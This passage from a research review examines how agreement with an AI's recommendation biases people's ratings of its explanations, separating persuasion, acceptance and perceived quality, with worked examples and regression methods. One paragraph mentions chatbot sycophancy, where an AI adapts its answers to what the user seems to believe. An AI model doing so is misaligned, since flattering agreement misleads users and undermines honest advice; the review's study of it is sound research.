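In the study with recorded explanations, timing started only after the recording had finished, so nobody could save time by skipping the explanation. People still took 1.8 times as long to decide when the AI contradicted them, almost exactly the ratio Spillner and colleagues found in the dropout study. Much of the difference in that study may therefore come from deciding rather than reading.

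Confidence rose more after agreement than it fell after contradiction, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. It is reasonable to become more confident when a second opinion agrees with yours, but a contrary opinion should then make you less confident. The average change of −0.09 after contradiction combines two reactions. In 176 trials, participants kept their diagnosis and lost 0.36 points of confidence. In the other 148, they switched and were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Even when participants kept their diagnosis, contradiction lowered confidence by less than half as much as confirmation raised it, but they may have been the people with the best grounds for their diagnosis.

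The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice would strengthen these effects, and they found no sign that it did. The explanation for a given diagnosis had the same wording whether it confirmed or contradicted the listener's choice. Also asking listeners how good the explanation was would have made the study a direct test of agreement bias.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, also assigned agreement at random. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to choose which of two places to go to to help seal off a crime area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from earlier interviews with police officers which place would fit professional judgment. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to escape by the motorway. Some recommendations came with a short explanation, such as that robbers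 often flee that way.

The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, on items such as whether the AI had used all the relevant information. Across 294 responses, trust was 0.38 points higher when the recommendation fitted professional judgment. This gap was 0.53 points without an explanation and 0.27 with one, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). Explanations had no significant effect on overall trust.

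Random assignment doesn't rule out AI error here. In each scenario, the recommendation that went against professional judgment was always for the same place, so it may have been worse advice. In the self-diagnosis study, by contrast, the same recommendation could confirm one participant's choice and contradict another's.

### Clinicians and their own reasoning

Clinicians also prefer advice that matches their initial judgments, which are often well founded. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that mental-health professionals and psychology students trusted and accepted an AI system's advice more when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of advice that did not match. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians in HIV care also described comparing an AI system's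 output with their own judgment to decide how much to trust it.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with help from an AI system. They gave its advice more weight when it matched their own mistaken estimate. Since the matching advice was also wrong, they can't have favoured it for its accuracy. The experiment had only 28 participants.

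These results concern only the AI's answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) also covers its reasons. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. In the first phase, they worked alone and chose reasons for each diagnosis from a fixed list of features, such as grey patterns or more than one colour. In the second phase they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its reasons, from the same list.

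Clinicians' average trust in the AI's decision was 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Showing the AI's reasons raised trust by about 18%. When the diagnoses matched, trust was only weakly correlated (0.087) with how much the AI's reasons overlapped with the clinician's own. The correlation was not significant in the second phase, when clinicians could not see the AI's reasons, so the small effect in the third phase, when they could, probably comes from reading them.

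These results don't clearly show that clinicians care about the AI's diagnosis and ignore its reasons. The trust gap between agreement and disagreement is hard to interpret because clinicians could see the AI's answer when they gave their diagnoses, and someone who distrusted the AI on a particular lesion would be more likely to give a different diagnosis. Some of the disagreement may therefore have resulted from low trust rather than caused it. Two clinicians' reasons for the same lesion overlapped no more with each other than with the AI's, so clinicians may be used to colleagues who reach the same diagnosis for different reasons.

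Other evidence suggests that people compare an AI system's reasons with their own when they interpret an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked participants to guess which of two labels an AI system had given to an image. Some participants saw highlighting on the parts of the image that had influenced the AI most. According to the theory, people start by expecting the AI to choose as they would, and then compare its highlighting with what they would have highlighted for each label. Predictions from a model of this process correlated at 0.86 with participants' guesses across 89 images. This result doesn't show that people give an AI system credit for sharing their reasons, only that they may use those reasons to work out what it decided.

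### Familiar reasons and unwelcome decisions

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), 698 participants each read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation. They ranked six styles of explanation for it, then wrote about their reasons. In 135 responses (19.3%), participants referred to particular facts that they considered critical or unnecessary to the decision. For example, one participant in the loan scenario wrote that "income matters".

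Ahn and colleagues interpret this as a preference for explanations that people can readily accept given what they already know or believe. That is different from agreeing with the decision, because a rejected applicant can accept that income matters and still think the refusal was wrong. The preference isn't clearly a bias, since someone who knows that lenders look at income has a good reason to prefer an explanation that mentions it. The 19.3% figure counts only people who happened to mention a particular fact, so it doesn't measure how strongly beliefs affected the rankings. Such comments were least common in the medical scenarios, where participants probably had fewer beliefs to draw on.

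The medical and film scenarios came in favourable and unfavourable versions, but the rankings can't show whether people mark down explanations for bad news. If bad news lowered someone's opinion of all six styles by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. Bad news may still change which explanation people want. Participants preferred a complete list of causes overall, but in the loan scenario they preferred to hear what would have led to approval, or how the applicant differed from a successful one.

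Some evidence suggests that unwelcome decisions reduce trust. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, cite a study by de Zoeten and colleagues in which people trusted a credit-scoring system less after a refusal, and one by Kizilcec in which students trusted a grading system less after getting a lower grade than they expected. In both studies, the outcome was both unwelcome and unexpected. To separate the two effects, researchers would need people who expected a bad outcome and either got it or got a better one.

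Chatbots raise a related problem, which researchers call sycophancy, when they adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. If users rate these answers highly, agreement bias is only one possible cause. An answer that agrees with the user usually gives different reasons from one that doesn't, and it may also be warmer or more flattering. People also don't always prefer to hear their own verdict, as Park and colleagues found with their AI advisors.

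### Disagreement and AI error

An AI system is more likely to be wrong when a reasonably competent person disagrees with it. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 65% of the time and an AI system 73% of the time, which are roughly the rates in the dropout study. If their mistakes are unrelated:

- They agree in 57% of cases, and the AI is wrong in 17% of those.
- They disagree in 43% of cases, and the AI is wrong in 41% of those.

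In practice, raters and the AI tend to get the same hard cases wrong, which narrows the difference. But wrong answers are often harder to defend, so even fair raters could give lower average scores when they disagreed with the AI.

An experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate agreement from ratings. In it, 218 participants judged how suitable six job applicants were, using scores from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of what had raised or lowered each score. After judging each applicant, participants said whether the algorithm had given the score they expected and how much they trusted it.

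Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 for the accurate scores and 2.53 for the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate scores were also less expected, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for the whole difference in trust. But because the unexpected scores tended to be inaccurate, these averages don't show whether people would also lose trust in a system whose scores were unexpected but accurate.

The correlations in the same paper are more informative. People who found the scores more unexpected trusted the algorithm less, both among the accurate scores (a correlation of −0.68) and among the inaccurate ones (−0.72). Accuracy did not vary within either set, so AI error can't explain these correlations. A general suspicion of algorithms might, because it could affect the answers to both questions.

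The bar charts did not make the inaccurate scores seem more unexpected. Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than participants who did not, even though the charts misrepresented facts they could check in the applicants' CVs.

An explanation can also affect the agreement that researchers later measure, as in the video-recognition study by Nourani and colleagues. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles with help from an AI system. In their comments, 35% sided with the AI's reasoning and 8% strongly disagreed with it. They commented after seeing the explanations, which may have persuaded some of them to agree. Researchers can then mistake a good explanation that changed people's minds for one that people rated highly because they already agreed.

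### How large and how general the effect is

The effect of agreement on trust varies a lot between studies. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference in trust was about 1.4 standard deviations among the clinicians diagnosing melanoma, which is very large, and 0.3 among the police officers, which is fairly small. (The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.) In the clinician study, which had less control over agreement, distrust could cause disagreement, and the AI was probably wrong more often when clinicians disagreed with it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that better control shrinks the effect, but it is a reason not to treat 1.4 as typical.

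Agreement affects how people respond to AI advice in many settings, including medicine, policing and predictions about students. It affects professionals as well as laypeople. But the effect may not carry over from one case to the next. Among 55 experts in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), those who had disagreed with the AI more often in the first part of the study were not significantly less likely to accept its advice later. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

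AI error could account for much of the trust gap in the melanoma study and for the difference in average trust in the job-applicant study. It could also have contributed to the longer decisions in the dropout study and the lower trust among police officers. It can't explain the self-diagnosis results, because the researchers decided when the AI would agree and used the same scripts for confirming and contradicting advice. Those results are the strongest evidence that agreement itself changes how people respond to an AI system, but they concern decisions, confidence and time. Deans-Browne and colleagues measured how much agreement raises ratings of human-written arguments, but none of these AI studies gives a comparable figure for explanations.

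## Being persuaded, accepting the recommendation and rating the explanation highly

People can accept an AI system's recommendation without being persuaded by its explanation, and they can also rate the explanation highly but not accept the recommendation. Researchers sometimes measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, for example by treating a high acceptance rate as proof that an explanation was persuasive. That inference is especially risky when many people already agreed with the recommendation, because they will usually accept it whatever the explanation.

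### Three outcomes

*Acceptance* means that a participant adopts the recommendation as their final answer, for whatever reason. *Persuasion* is the change in belief or decision that the explanation causes, beyond any change caused by the recommendation alone. *Perceived quality* is how good, convincing or helpful a participant says the explanation is.

Any of the three can occur without the other two. In the promotion example, the parent who had already decided to avoid the new manager shows acceptance alone. The parent in debt, who likes the reasons but is as sure about taking the job as before, shows perceived quality alone. A third parent could show persuasion alone. This parent starts out 90% sure about taking the job, and the line about being around for the children lowers that to 65%. The parent still takes the job, and tells the researchers that the explanation was a string of clichés.

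A fourth parent had been leaning towards taking the job but barely glances at the chatbot's reasons and declines only because the chatbot recommended it. Someone who compared only the parent's decisions before and after the explanation would wrongly count this as persuasion.

Researchers can measure acceptance from a person's final answer and perceived quality with a questionnaire. They have to estimate persuasion by comparing groups, because it depends on what each person would have decided without the explanation, which researchers can't observe.

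### Measuring persuasion

The comparison needs a group that sees the recommendation with no explanation:

Persuasion = (change among people shown the recommendation and the explanation) − (change among people shown the recommendation alone)

An explanation can change how many people choose the recommended option or how likely they think it is to be right. Researchers should assign people to two groups at random so that, apart from the explanation, the groups differ only by chance.

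Here is an example with invented numbers. The chatbot advises 200 parents to decline a promotion, and half of them also see its reasons.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Would decline before the advice** | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| **Would decline after the advice** | 55 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| **Change** | 15 points | 23 points |

Persuasion is 23 − 15 = 8 percentage points. Acceptance in the second group is much higher, at 63%, but 40 of those percentage points come from parents who already wanted to decline, and about 15 more come from parents who would have changed their minds without being given any reasons.

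Now suppose that the chatbot advises another 200 parents to read a contract before signing it. In both groups, 90% already meant to read it, and 95% mean to after the advice. Acceptance is 95%, but persuasion is zero. A researcher who compared acceptance rates would conclude that the contract explanation worked better than the promotion one, even though the contract explanation had no effect.

Even after excluding everyone who already agreed with the recommendation, some people will switch without an explanation. Of the 60 parents in each promotion group who had planned to take the job, 23 (38%) switched after seeing the explanation, but 15 (25%) switched after seeing only the recommendation. Switching rates like those in the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues therefore also need to be compared with those of a recommendation-only group.

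The 8 points are a net figure. The explanation might have won over 12 parents and put off 4, and a bad enough explanation could put off more than it won over, making persuasion negative. Counting decisions also misses changes in confidence, as with the parent who went from 90% to 65% sure, or people who already agreed and became more confident. Asking people how sure they are, as well as what they would do, captures these changes.

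If people are randomly assigned to large groups, researchers can estimate persuasion from the final answers alone (63 − 55 is also 8). They still need initial judgments to find out whether people who already agreed with the recommendation rated the explanation more highly.

### High acceptance with little persuasion

A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs, had both a recommendation-only group and a group with no AI at all. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 people to screen 48 entries to a health competition. The language model GPT-4 had recommended advancing or rejecting each entry. Screeners worked without the AI, with its recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons. Their decisions matched the AI's recommendations at these rates:

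| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance** | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| **Reject on a factual criterion** | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| **Reject on a subjective criterion** | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Factual criteria included whether the entrant had a prototype, and subjective ones included whether the entry was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. The column without AI shows how often people would have made the same choice anyway.

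Acceptance was highest for recommendations to advance, where the reasons added nothing. It was lowest for subjective rejections, where the reasons added about 12 points. The 3-point drop for factual rejections could easily be due to chance. Ranking the explanations by acceptance would have almost reversed their order by how much they persuaded people. In every row, the bare recommendation had at least as large an effect as the reasons, and usually a much larger one.

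The extra persuasion does not seem to have improved the decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that screeners chose better with AI than without it, but no better with reasons than with recommendations alone. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a press report on a 2026 version, Wright (2026) adds that the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests, based on the findings, that withholding the reasons is the cleanest option in this kind of screening.

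Persuasion was also modest in a study of used-car prices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Calculated from the published figures, the rate at which people followed the advice was 67.5% without a written explanation and 71.5% with one, so the explanations account for about 4 points. The study did not record what people thought of the prices before they saw the advice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 67.5% came from people who already agreed with it.

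The explanations made people's decisions slightly more accurate. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not detectably change how often people overrode wrong advice. But when an AI system is right three times out of four, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to improve their accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show that people weighed the reasons carefully.

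Some participants in the study by Mishra and colleagues also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. This raised acceptance by about 5 points, and the increase came when the two verdicts agreed. The cars had been chosen so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants had little way of knowing that, and matching verdicts would often be a good sign, so their reaction was understandable. Still, it shows that people can be influenced by grounds that carry no information in the cases they are judging.

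An explanation written to persuade may not persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase this further. Accuracy hardly changed. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on predictions that were wrong.

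### Arguments that seem better but move nobody

None of these experiments shows how perceived quality relates to persuasion. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, come closer to showing this. They gave 1,269 people advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, then asked whether pushing him was right. For some people, the researchers removed the supporting argument and left only the advice. They also attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

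| | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral adviser: think pushing is right if advised for / against it** | 75% / 18% | 78% / 19% |
| **ChatGPT: think pushing is right if advised for / against it** | 70% / 27% | 77% / 23% |
| **Moral adviser: plausibility of the advice (0 to 6)** | 3.76 | 3.12 |
| **ChatGPT: plausibility of the advice (0 to 6)** | 3.95 | 3.29 |

People rated the advice about two thirds of a point more plausible when it came with an argument, whichever adviser gave it, but they were no more likely to follow it. Changing the moral adviser's advice from "against" to "for" shifted opinion by 57 points with an argument and 59 without, while the same change in ChatGPT's advice shifted it by 43 and 54 points, respectively.

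On these figures, the arguments reduced the influence of the advice by an average of 6.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 16 points to an increase of 3, so the arguments may have made no difference, but they are unlikely to have increased the advice's influence much. The advice itself had a very large effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma, whether or not it comes with reasons.

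Krügel and colleagues think that people found the advice plausible because they had followed it, not the other way round. Everyone rated plausibility after giving their own judgment, and people who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated it 4.31, compared with 3.95 among everyone who read it. That fits both agreement bias and the simpler idea that people follow advice they find plausible. Krügel and colleagues point out that people who followed the advice rated identical text more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from the moral adviser (3.79), perhaps to make up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. But people chose whether to follow the advice, so the two groups of followers may have differed from the start. Among everyone who read the reasoned advice, the gap between ChatGPT and the moral adviser was only 0.19.

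The experiment was run in May 2023 with a few sentences that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model's arguments would be. It also used a single dilemma. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got the opposite result with 18 moral dilemmas. Participants heard recorded answers from a supposed AI system, most of which went against common moral opinion. They conformed much more (by 0.8 standard deviations) when each answer came with a sentence or two about ethical principles.

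That result needs confirming because the conformity score is hard to interpret. It measures how far people's answers were from those of a control group that did not hear from an AI, and Venerina and colleagues count a smaller distance as more conformity. But people who gave in to unusual advice should end up further from the control group. For now, the safest conclusion is that reasons sometimes, but not always, add to the influence of moral advice, and that a higher plausibility rating is not evidence that the reasons added influence.

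### Praise without a change in behaviour

Professionals can also welcome explanations that don't change their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. Sixteen nurses and ward managers each used two versions and could accept or decline six suggestions in each. One version added a short reason to every suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

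Participants accepted 4.44 suggestions on average without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same (5.69 and 5.75 out of 7). Yet in interviews and comments made while they worked, 32 of 49 remarks about explanations were positive and only four were negative. Several people said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. If the researchers had relied on those remarks, they would have reported a persuasive effect that doesn't appear in the decisions.

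The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and a few of them never noticed the reasons. The questionnaires also showed no significant difference between the versions. The praise came only from what participants said aloud, and people may be generous about a program when they are talking to those who built it.

Eye tracking showed that when the suggestions came with reasons, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions (24% instead of 19%) and a smaller share looking at the shift plan itself (65% instead of 73%). Rollwagen and colleagues think people took the reasons as reassurance and checked less for themselves. But some of the change is due to having more text to read, and looking at the plan less is only a problem if people miss mistakes as a result.

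If explanations work mainly by reassuring people, empty ones might work just as well. Researchers can test this by adding a group that sees an explanation with no content, such as "our analysis supports this change". Without that group, comparing recommendations with and without explanations can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of having any explanation at all.

### Revealing the recommendation before the explanation

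Researchers can show the same people the recommendation first and the explanation afterwards, instead of comparing groups. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which asked 27 people to find the missing panel in a series of visual patterns. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most.

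| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose by almost 13 points after people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same after they saw the explanation. Confidence changed little after the answer but rose after the explanation. The explanations therefore seem to have made people surer of their answers without making those answers more accurate.

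This design, called staged reveal, needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves, and it also records their initial judgment. But it assumes that nothing would have changed between the second and third answers without the explanation. People may grow more confident just from looking at a puzzle for a third time, and the only way to rule that out is to give another group a third look with no explanation. Staged reveal may also underestimate persuasion, because someone who has just rejected the AI's answer may be reluctant to back down a moment later, even though the same explanation might have persuaded them if they had seen it straight away.

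Accuracy doesn't directly measure persuasion either. If an explanation moves five people from a wrong answer to the right one and five others from the right answer to a wrong one, it has persuaded ten people but left accuracy unchanged. To measure persuasion, researchers should count how many people switched to the AI's answer and how many switched away from it at each stage. A rise in confidence is also ambiguous, because people rated their confidence in their own answer, which was not always the AI's.

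Cohen and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the pattern depends on the task. With 100 new participants and similar visual puzzles, they again found no evidence that explanations improved accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone. But 80 people who worked on verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test did better with explanations written by a language model, getting 72.5% right compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The AI was right 60% of the time.

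With these explanations, participants accepted the AI's correct answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and, when the AI was wrong, more often found the right answer themselves (47.5% instead of 27.5%), so the explanations did more than make people compliant. Participants also rated them highly for clarity and trust. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large. The explanations may have helped because readers can check a verbal argument against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. In tasks like this, perceived quality and usefulness may go together, which is a reason to measure both rather than assume they always conflict.

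### Selling an item or helping people judge it

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest things like books and films, ran into a similar problem two decades ago. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) distinguished two goals an explanation can have. Promotion means getting people to choose an item, and satisfaction means helping them judge it accurately so that they end up with items they like.

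To measure whether an explanation helped people predict how much they would like a book, Bilgic and Mooney had them rate the book based on the explanation, then rate it again once they knew more about it. A good explanation makes the two ratings match. If someone expects to give a book 5 stars and ends up giving it 3, the explanation led them to overestimate the book, however convincing it seemed. Bilgic and Mooney found that a popular kind of explanation, which showed how users with similar tastes had rated the book, led people to expect too much.

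This test has no recommendation-only group, so it doesn't measure persuasion as defined here. But its second rating shows when an explanation has persuaded someone to choose a bad book, which the persuasion formula would count as a success. The test only works where people can find out later whether the advice was good. A parent who turns down a promotion, for example, never learns how accepting it would have gone.

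Asking people separately about each goal helps, but their answers may still overlap. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) developed measures for seven goals of explanations, including persuasiveness, transparency, trust and helping people make good decisions, and found that the seven were not independent. In the nurse-scheduling study, too, participants who gave the explanations higher ratings tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.71). Such overlaps could mean that good explanations achieve several goals at once, or that people answer every question from one overall impression. If that impression includes whether they liked the recommendation, adding questions will not remove agreement bias.

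### What the question asks

A questionnaire can also invite agreement bias by its wording. Krügel and colleagues asked how plausible people found the *advice*. That was sensible, because half the participants had no argument to rate, but it means that a high score could reflect approval of the advice, of the argument or of both. Here is what an honest answer to some common kinds of question depends on:

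| Question | What an honest answer depends on |
|---|---|
| "Do you agree with the advice?" | The recommendation |
| "Did the explanation change your mind?" | What the person thought before, and whether they can tell what moved them |
| "Was this convincing?" | The recommendation, the reasons, or both |
| "Was the explanation easy to follow?" | Clarity |
| "Do these reasons support the advice, whether or not you agree with it?" | Support |

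"Was this convincing?" is an especially poor question because people can reasonably read it in several ways, only some of which concern the explanation. A parent who already wanted to decline the promotion might say yes because they agree with the conclusion, or no because they didn't need convincing. A parent who needs the money might say no because they are still taking the job, even if they think the reasons are good.

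The question about support is better because it asks people to set their own view aside. With an added instruction to take the reasons as true, the question becomes: "Suppose that everything in the explanation is true. How strongly does it favour declining the promotion, whether or not you would decline?"

Some evidence suggests that instructions can help. In *Debiasing by Instruction*, Evans, Newstead and colleagues (1994) found that people judging syllogisms showed less belief bias when the instructions put more stress on what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. But syllogisms have a definite right answer, which makes it easier to explain what to ignore. On everyday issues, the students studied by Edwards and Smith and by Taber and Lodge still showed a good deal of bias despite the instructions they were given. All of those students got the instructions, so the results can't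 show how much worse the bias would have been without them.

None of the AI studies described here compares wordings directly. Researchers could do this simply by showing everyone the same recommendations and explanations, then asking a random half whether each explanation was convincing and the other half how strongly the reasons support the advice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who agree with the advice give scores 2 points higher than people who disagree when asked the first question, and 1.2 points higher when asked the second. The second wording would have narrowed the gap by 0.8 points, but that might not all be a reduction in bias, since part of the gap on the first question may be reasonable.

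Participants may also overlook the words "whether or not you agree with it", which two practice items would reveal. "Paris is the capital of France because its name has five letters" has a true conclusion and a useless reason, so anyone who says the reason strongly supports the conclusion has probably rated the conclusion instead. The second item should have a false conclusion that would follow if the stated facts were true, to identify people who give low ratings to anything they disbelieve.

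It may also help to ask people separately, on the same screen, what they think of the recommendation. Otherwise, someone who thinks the recommendation is terrible may express that by giving the explanation a low rating.

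## When to record agreement and how to adjust for it

To separate agreement from the quality of an explanation, researchers need to know who agreed with the recommendation. They can ask participants for their own answer before showing the recommendation, guess that answer from a questionnaire, or ask afterwards whether participants agree. They can then compare explanations statistically among people with similar views. This comparison works properly only if the explanation could not have changed the measure of agreement, and even then it doesn't show how much of a rating is due to agreement bias.

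### Measuring agreement

The most direct method is to record an initial judgment, such as "accept" or "decline" in the promotion example. Many studies already do this for other reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used a step-by-step procedure, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

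Recording only "accept" or "decline" leaves out how sure the person was. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with the participant's own. If that held across the whole scale, the most confident participants would have had about a ninth of the odds of the least confident (0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11). Confidence may also affect how people judge an adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) tests whether people use their own confidence to judge an adviser's reliability when nobody tells them who was right.

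When there are two options, researchers can combine the participant's answer and confidence into one number, the probability the participant gave to the recommended option. If the chatbot recommends declining a job, a parent who is 90% sure about taking it gives "decline" 10%, and one who is 55% sure gives it 45%. Both disagree with the chatbot, the second only slightly. Researchers need a separate question to measure how much participants care about the decision.

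When the answer is a number, disagreement can be measured as the distance between the AI's estimate and the person's own. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, pathologists estimated percentages of tumour cells, and the researchers split the AI's estimates into matching and conflicting advice at the median distance from the pathologist's own estimate, which was 15 percentage points. A split like this is easy to report, but it treats a difference of 16 points like one of 60 and unlike one of 14. Using the distance itself keeps that information, which matters because, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes, people may heavily discount advice that is far from their own opinion.

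Researchers can also infer agreement from a questionnaire about values, as Park and colleagues did in their study of AI advisors. This avoids asking people to commit to an answer, and one questionnaire can cover many cases. But it misses details specific to a case. For example, a parent who puts career first on the questionnaire may still want to decline a new role because the manager is a bully.

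These mistakes make adjustment less effective. In the earlier example, methods A and B were equally good, but A had a false lead of 0.6 points. If the questionnaire misclassified one person in five, A would still lead by about 0.3 points among people classed as agreeing, and by the full 0.6 among those classed as disagreeing.

The remaining option is to ask "Do you agree with the recommendation?" after people have read the explanation. This measures acceptance rather than prior opinion, because it doesn't distinguish people who already agreed from people the explanation persuaded.

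### The standard model

The usual way to adjust for agreement is a regression, which describes each rating as a sum of several parts:

rating = β₀ + β₁E + β₂A + β₃(E × A) + participant + item + error

Here *E* is 0 for a plain explanation and 1 for a detailed one, and *A* is 1 if the participant's initial judgment matched the recommendation and 0 otherwise. An item is one case, such as one parent's dilemma with its recommendation. The error is whatever the other terms don't explain.

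Suppose that the average ratings are:

| | Disagreed at first | Agreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain explanation** | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| **Detailed explanation** | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The model then gives these values:

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **β₀, baseline** | 3.0 | Rating of the plain explanation by people who disagreed |
| **β₁, explanation** | +1.0 | Advantage of the detailed explanation among people who disagreed |
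| **β₂, agreement** | +2.0 | Gap between people who agreed and disagreed when the explanation was plain |
| **β₃, interaction** | −0.5 | Change in that gap when the explanation was detailed (from 2.0 to 1.5) |

With this coding, β₁ is the advantage of the detailed explanation among people who disagreed, not overall. Among people who agreed, the advantage is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The overall advantage is 0.75 if half of all readers agree and 0.6 if 80% agree. Researchers who report an overall advantage should therefore state the mix of readers they assumed.

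The simple version of this analysis, which needs no regression, compares the two explanations separately among people who agreed with the recommendation and people who disagreed. Suppose that 70% of those who read the plain explanation had agreed, but only 30% of those who read the detailed one. The raw averages could be nearly tied, at 4.40 for the plain explanation and 4.45 for the detailed one, even though the detailed explanation leads by 0.5 among people who agreed and by 1.0 among people who disagreed.

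The interaction between agreement and explanation quality needs careful interpretation because ratings can't go above 7. People who agree may already give the plain explanation a 6 or 7, which leaves little room for a better one to score higher. The gap between them and people who disagree would then narrow even if the better explanation impressed everyone equally. Models designed for ordered categories can help with this, as can checking how many people gave the top score.

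The participant and item terms allow for generous raters and for cases where every explanation does well. They also stop the analysis from treating 15 ratings by one person as if they came from 15 people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Spillner and colleagues used this kind of model to analyse how long people took to make their final choice in the dropout study. Differences between participants accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the explanation, agreement and the other measured factors left unexplained, while differences between the 15 students they judged accounted for only 1%. Ratings of explanations could easily show a different pattern, since some recommendations are much easier to justify than others.

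### Adjusting for something the explanation changed

The model goes wrong if *A* records agreement after participants have seen the explanation, because the explanation may have changed whether they agree. Agreement measured this late is a *post-treatment variable*.

Suppose two groups of 100 people read the same recommendation, one with a plain explanation and the other with a persuasive one. In each group, 50 enthusiasts rate the explanation 6 and 50 sceptics rate it 3. The plain explanation convinces none of the sceptics to accept the recommendation, while the persuasive one convinces 25, who still rate it 3.

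| | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rating, everyone** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **People who finally agree** | 50 enthusiasts | 50 enthusiasts and 25 converts |
| **Their average rating** | 6 | 5 |
| **People who finally disagree** | 50 sceptics | 25 sceptics |
| **Their average rating** | 3 | 3 |

The ratings were identical, but the persuasive explanation seems a point worse among people who agree and no better among people who disagree. It seems worse only because it won over people who gave low ratings, which lowered the average among those who agree. A regression that adjusted for final agreement, without an interaction, would put it 0.64 points behind. If researchers adjusted for initial judgments instead, they would compare enthusiasts with enthusiasts (6 and 6) and sceptics with sceptics (3 and 3), and correctly find no difference.

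The error can also go the other way. If an explanation were so clumsy that it turned 25 enthusiasts against the recommendation, but they still rated the explanation 6, the average rating among people who end up disagreeing would rise from 3 to 4. The clumsy explanation would then look better than the plain one.

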